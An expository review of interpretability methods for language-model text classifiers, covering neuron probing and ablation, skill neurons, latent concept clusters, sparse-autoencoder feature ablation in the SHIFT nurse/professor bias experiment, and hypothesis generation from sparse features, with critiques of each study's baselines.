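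The label can take two forms. In some systems, a small classifier turns the activations into a logit for each label, much as the last layer of an image network does. In others, the model writes the label as a word, such as "great" for a positive review or "terrible" for a negative one, and the quantity to explain is the difference between the logits of those two words.

### Ranking neurons with a probe

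Much of the early work on text used probes, simple classifiers that predict a property from a model's activations. Antverg and Belinkov (2021), in *On the Pitfalls of Analyzing Individual Neurons in Language Models*, compared two probe-based rankings of neurons with a simpler ranking of their own. They worked mainly with M-BERT, an older multilingual model, and grammatical properties such as tense and gender. They treated each of the 768 numbers that represent a word at a layer's output as a neuron.

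- The linear ranking trains a linear probe and orders the neurons by the size of their weights.
- The Gaussian ranking assumes that activations follow bell curves and adds one neuron at a time, always choosing the one that most improves the prediction.
- The difference ranking needs no probe. For tense, a neuron's score is the gap between its mean activation on past-tense words and its mean on present-tense words.

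A neuron's scale has opposite effects on the linear and difference rankings, as it does on gradients and mean activations. Larger activations widen the gap between the neuron's means but reduce the weight required in a linear probe.

Researchers usually judged a ranking of neurons by training the probe on only the top ones and measuring the probe's accuracy. Antverg and Belinkov objected that accuracy measured this way depends on both the quality of the ranking and the quality of the probe. They tried each ranking with both probes and added reversed and random rankings for comparison.

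In almost half of 156 combinations of language, property and layer, top-ranked neurons did better than random ones, and random ones did better than bottom-ranked ones, as expected. In many of the others, the Gaussian probe with random or even bottom-ranked neurons beat the linear probe with its own top-ranked neurons. Elsewhere, the Gaussian probe failed and the linear probe beat it in the same way. A good probe could therefore reach high accuracy even with a bad list of neurons.

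Memorisation explains part of this. When the researchers gave each word a random label, the Gaussian probe was better at learning those labels, relative to its accuracy on the real task. A probe that has memorised which words are pronouns can score well even if the neurons don't represent anything about pronouns in general.

### Readable but not used

A neuron can also predict a property that the model never reads from it. To test for this, Antverg and Belinkov altered the top neurons and checked which word the model then predicted. If they had found the neurons that the model uses for tense, altering them should change "makes" to "made", the past tense of the same verb.

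Setting neurons to zero did very little. In most cases they could zero about 400 of the 768 neurons in layer 2 without affecting the output. They had more success when they moved the activations towards the other value of the property:

new activation = old activation + α × (mean for the other value − mean for the current value)

The multiplier α fell from 8 for the top-ranked neuron to 0 for the lowest. In layer 2, moving the values of the 50 neurons placed highest by the difference ranking changed the gender of Spanish words, and nothing else about them, in 37% of cases, while setting those values to zero never did.

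The table shows how often each ranking produced the intended change in layer 12. The number in brackets is how many neurons the researchers had altered when the success rate levelled off.

| Property | Linear ranking | Gaussian ranking | Difference ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| English tense | 51% (60) | 41% (120) | 46% (30) |
| Spanish number | 23% (150) | 16% (140) | 40% (80) |
| Spanish gender | 26% (130) | 16% (110) | 35% (60) |

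The Gaussian ranking had been the best for choosing small sets of neurons to read a property from, but it came last in every row here. Antverg and Belinkov conclude that the information a model encodes overlaps with the information it uses, but the two are not the same.

However, the comparison favours the difference ranking, because the formula moves each neuron by a multiple of the gap between its means, and this ranking selects the neurons with the largest gaps. Its neurons move furthest, which could account for some of its success. The moves are also so large that a neuron with means of 1 and 1.5 could go from 1 to 5, far past the 1.5 it was supposed to match. A fairer test would make the total change equal for all rankings.

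In a newer experiment, Shan and Mueller (2025, *Measuring Mechanistic Independence*) looked for sparse autoencoder features behind demographic bias in the language model Gemma-2-9B. They selected features either by attribution, which estimates their effect on the output, or by correlation. Ablating the features chosen by attribution reduced racial and gender stereotypes about professions and left the model's recognition of names intact. For bias about education, ablating the features chosen by correlation worked better. Correlation is therefore not always the worse guide to what a model uses, and testing both sets of features by ablation seems wiser than trusting either.

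### One neuron that predicts the label

Some neurons predict a label well without a probe. Wang, Wen and colleagues found such neurons in RoBERTa, a model similar to BERT, after prompt tuning (*Finding Skill Neurons in Pre-trained Transformer-based Language Models*, 2022). Prompt tuning places a few vectors before the text and adjusts them, but not the model's weights, until the model fills a blank with the right label word.

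The researchers then read each neuron's activation on the trained vectors, so they didn't have to average over the words of the text. They treated a neuron as a one-question classifier:

1. Find the neuron's mean activation over the training texts.
2. Predict "positive" when the activation is above the mean and "negative" otherwise.
3. Measure the accuracy on other texts. If it is below 50%, swap the two labels.

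A neuron that classifies 8 of 100 reviews correctly gets the same score as one that classifies 92 correctly. Each neuron's final score is its best score across the trained vectors, averaged over five rounds of prompt tuning.

| Task | Whole model | Top skill neurons |
|---|---|---|
| SST-2, sentiment of sentences from film reviews | 91.8% | 91.6% |
| IMDB, sentiment of film reviews | 91.6% | 92.0% |
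| TweetEval, sentiment of tweets | 70.0% | 56.0% |
| MNLI, whether one sentence follows from another | 76.8% | 74.7% |

For the two film-review tasks, the last column shows the accuracy of a single neuron. The other two tasks have three labels, so Wang and colleagues combined the best neurons from several two-way questions. The single-neuron figures are probably a little too high, because the researchers chose the best of many neurons using the same accuracy they report.

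Prompt tuning doesn't seem to create these skill neurons. With random prompt vectors in place of trained ones, the best neuron for SST-2 still reached 78.1% accuracy, compared with 52.8% in a model with random weights. The model does depend on the skill neurons, since adding noise to their activations reduced its accuracy much more than adding noise to those of random neurons.

In another test, Wang and colleagues kept only the top 2% of neurons active in nine of the model's twelve layers and fixed the rest at their means. Accuracy fell from 91.8% to 89.3% on SST-2 and from 76.8% to 70.0% on MNLI. This resembles a test of faithfulness, but they tuned the prompts on the reduced model, which may have helped compensate for the fixed neurons.

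A very accurate neuron mostly repeats the label, as does a feature that is active on every church, so it reveals little about latent reasons. A neuron that is high on nearly all positive reviews can't separate those that praise the acting from those that praise the plot. Naming the neuron after the tokens with the highest average activation doesn't help either, since those for the top SST-2 neuron included "starters" and "village". Finding the reasons would require looking at what drives that neuron in earlier layers, or at which other neurons vary among the positive reviews.

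One neuron may also be active for several labels at different strengths. If it outputs about 2 on joyful texts and about 5 on angry ones, setting it to zero would disturb both labels. *Neurons Speak in Ranges* (2025) therefore compares masking whole neurons with masking only a range of their activations, using GPT-2 and a small Llama model. It measures accuracy on the chosen label and on the others.

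### Masking neurons for correct answers

In *Soft Reasoning*, Zhu, Zhao and colleagues (2025) produced a large effect by masking about 5% of the neurons in a LLaMA language model, though they studied correct answers to reasoning questions rather than text labels. To choose these neurons, they sampled many answers to the same question and separated the correct from the incorrect. They took the quarter of neurons that were active most often, ranked those by mean activation on correct answers minus mean activation on incorrect ones, and kept the top fifth.

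| Neurons masked | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 62.14% |
| The same number, chosen at random | 41.89% |
| Neurons selected for each question | 13.27% |

Masking random neurons lowered the score by 20 points, and masking the selected neurons lowered it by 49, so the selected neurons matter more than average. But they all came from the most active quarter, while the random ones apparently came from the whole model. Masking a rarely active neuron usually changes nothing. Drawing the random neurons from the same active quarter would show how much of the gap comes from selecting neurons by the difference between correct and incorrect answers.

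Neurons were also selected separately for each question. A neuron that is more active on correct answers to one question may simply help produce that answer. The result therefore doesn't identify neurons for correct reasoning in general, let alone the different reasons for one label.

### Names for the neurons of a news classifier

In *Hidden Neuron Activation Analysis on Labeled Text Data*, Das, Dalal and Hitzler (2025) took the method that Dalal had helped develop for photos and applied it to a small network that sorts news stories into "World", "Sports", "Business" and "Sci/Tech". For each of 64 neurons in the last layer before the output, they compared the words in stories that activated it strongly with those in stories that activated it weakly. They turned the distinctive words into concept names and asked GPT-4 to write sentences with and without each concept.

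Of the 53 testable neurons, 25 passed both rounds of testing. To pass a round, a neuron had to activate strongly on at least 8 of 10 matching sentences. One of these 25 neurons responded to 90% of the sentences about software, code or the internet and to 20% of the others.

Most of the names nearly repeat the labels, and seven of the 25 neurons share a name that combines Iraq, Baghdad and the Gaza Strip. The shared name could still reveal a shortcut, if the network relies on place names to label a story "World". A report on a football match in Baghdad would be a good test. Das and colleagues conclude that the concepts influence the network's output, but they didn't ablate any neurons or edit any stories to see whether the label changed.

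### Clusters of words in context

*Latent Concept-based Explanation of NLP Models* (Yu, Dalvi and colleagues, 2024) introduces latent concept attribution, which groups words by their full lists of activations instead of selecting neurons. A word's activations depend on its context, so "trump" as a verb can fall into a different group from "Trump" as a surname.

1. Record the activations of words throughout the training texts, using up to 20 occurrences of each word.
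2. Cluster the lists of activations into 400 or 600 groups, which the researchers call latent concepts.
3. For a new text, use integrated gradients to find the tokens that account for half of the attribution to the label.
4. Assign each of these tokens to a group.
5. Ask a language model what the text has in common with the other members of the group.

In a RoBERTa sentiment classifier, the groups changed from layer to layer. For one negative review, the most important word at the start of the network belonged to a group of comparatives and superlatives, both positive and negative. In a middle layer, the group contained negative adjectives and adverbs. In the last layer, the classification token mattered most, so its group consisted of whole reviews.

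A group can also help explain a mistake. BERT, for instance, labelled a negative review "positive", and the reviews in its group had mixed opinions. Replacing "laughing" with "kidding" moved the review to another group and corrected the label. Four annotators judged 50 such explanations and found that the groups helped them understand 44 of the predictions, while the language model's summaries helped with only 17.

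Yu and colleagues tested whether the groups matter to the classifier by subtracting the average activation in the most important group from the special token's activations. For comparison, they subtracted a random vector of the same length.

| Task (RoBERTa) | Labels changed by subtracting the group | Labels changed by subtracting a random vector |
|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | 43.98% | 0.14% |
| Toxicity | 46.44% | 0.13% |
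| Whether one sentence follows from another | 8.83% | 0.55% |

This shows that the groups contain information the classifier needs, but that information may be only the label. In RoBERTa's last layer, 95% of the sentiment groups consisted almost entirely of texts with the same label. Subtracting the average positive review from a positive review should weaken the label, whatever the reason for it. A random vector is also an easy baseline to beat, because in hundreds of dimensions it will rarely point in a direction that matters to the classifier.

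A stricter test would subtract a different group with the same label. If that changed the label just as often, the result would show only that the review resembles other positive reviews. *Cross-Layer Discrete Concept Discovery for Interpreting Language Models* (2025) removes a group more carefully, using a projection that takes out exactly as much of the group's direction as the text contains. If the text's activations are (3, 1) and the group's are (2, 0), subtraction leaves (1, 1), while projection leaves (0, 1). Projection would still need the stricter comparison.

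Yu and colleagues explain one prediction at a time. But the groups come from the whole training set, so one could also count how many positive reviews fall into each group and treat the groups with many as candidate reasons for the label.

### Nurses, professors and gender

*Sparse Feature Circuits* (Marks and colleagues, 2024) describes the clearest attempt to find and remove a reason behind a text label. In its experiment, a classifier decides from a short biography whether someone is a nurse or a professor. Every nurse in the training data was a woman and every professor was a man, so the classifier could get every label right by learning either profession or gender. Methods such as NeuronTune, which start from a classifier's mistakes, would then have none to start from.

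A balanced test set, with equal numbers of male nurses, female nurses, male professors and female professors, separates the two reasons. The table shows how two perfect classifiers, one for each reason, would score on it.

| The classifier relies on | Accuracy for profession | Accuracy for gender | Worst of the four groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| gender only | 50% | 100% | 0% |
| profession only | 100% | 50% | 100% |

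Marks and colleagues corrected the classifier without balanced data, using sparse autoencoders and a procedure they call SHIFT. They first estimated which features had the largest effect on the classifier's output. A person then inspected each of these features and judged whether it was relevant to the task. Finally, they ablated the irrelevant features and could then train the classifier further on the original data.

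In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, researchers ablated one feature because it responded to female-related words in biographies of women. They judged another, which responded to words such as "nurse" and "RN", to be probably relevant to the profession. A third responded to passages about science and academia. According to the project page, the corrected classifier performed as well as one trained directly on balanced data.

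This result is stronger than a list of plausible names, because the human judgements predicted how the classifier would behave on people unlike any in its training data. But the judgements here were fairly easy. A feature for "women's health" would be harder to classify, because it gives information about both a nurse's work and, in this dataset, the nurse's gender.

Another objection is that the task is too simple to show the value of sparse autoencoders. *SHIFT relies on token-level features to de-bias Bias in Bios* argues that features for specific tokens would have been enough. Gender shows up in words such as "she" and "his", and deleting gendered words can match SHIFT's performance. The experiment still shows that ablating features can remove an unwanted reason thoroughly enough to change the classifier. It doesn't show that this requires an autoencoder, or that the method would find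 a reason that isn't tied to particular words, such as a writer's tone.

An autoencoder can also miss part of what the classifier uses. *Decoding Dark Matter* (2024) reconstructs the network of features behind the same kind of classifier on the small language model Pythia-70M. This network contains features for nursing and academia, as well as error terms, which are the parts of the activations that the autoencoders fail to reproduce. Some of these error terms affect the output. A person can't tell whether an error term is about gender, so gender information could remain there after the ablation.

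The result has at least held up on other models. *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (2026) repeats the experiment on three language models with a different selection method, CircuitLasso. CircuitLasso reached about the same accuracy for profession as SHIFT, kept accuracy for gender near the ideal 50%, and needed fewer features and much less computing time. But the task is the same, so the objection about gendered words still applies.

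### Concepts that predict the labels

Researchers can also use sparse features to find possible reasons when there is no classifier to explain. *Sparse Autoencoders for Hypothesis Generation* (Movva and colleagues, 2025) does this in three steps, which *Conditional Hypothesis Generation for LLM-Based Text Analysis with Researcher-Specified Covariates* (2026) summarises.

1. A model turns each text into a list of numbers, and a sparse autoencoder rewrites the list as a few active features.
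2. A statistical model selects the features that best predict the label.
3. A language model compares texts that activate a selected feature strongly with texts that don't activate it, and describes the difference in a sentence.

The statistical model can be LASSO, a regression that keeps most of its weights at zero by minimising:

prediction error + λ × sum of the absolute weights

A larger λ gives a shorter list. When two features carry nearly the same information, such as one for "she" and one for "her", LASSO may keep only one of them. A concept can therefore be related to the label even if its feature is missing from the list.

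The third step produces hypotheses such as "the biography mentions patient care". The main attraction is that nobody has to think of the concept in advance. *Position: Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns* (2025) argues that other methods often match autoencoders when people already know which concept they want, but are less suited to listing concepts nobody has thought of.

These hypotheses describe the dataset. The features come from a separate model's representation of the texts, and the labels may come from people, so the procedure would give the same list whatever classifier was later trained. On the biographies of female nurses and male professors, the procedure could select a feature for "she" even if the classifier used only medical words. *Position* makes the same distinction between concepts that predict a target variable and concepts that are active while a language model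 completes a task.

Replacing the human labels with a classifier's own outputs would make the list describe which texts that classifier gives a label, including the ones it gets wrong. But suppose the classifier outputs "nurse" only when a biography mentions a hospital, and nine out of ten such biographies also contain "she". If the autoencoder has no good feature for hospitals, LASSO may well select "she" instead. Changing "she" to "he" and running the classifier again would expose the mistake, because the label would stay the same.

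*Conditional Hypothesis Generation* adds a way to account for variables the researcher already knows about. For example, one could select features that still help to predict the profession after controlling for the person's gender. This would remove "she" from the list in a dataset with some male nurses. It can't help with the biographies that Marks and colleagues used for training, because gender fully predicts profession in them.
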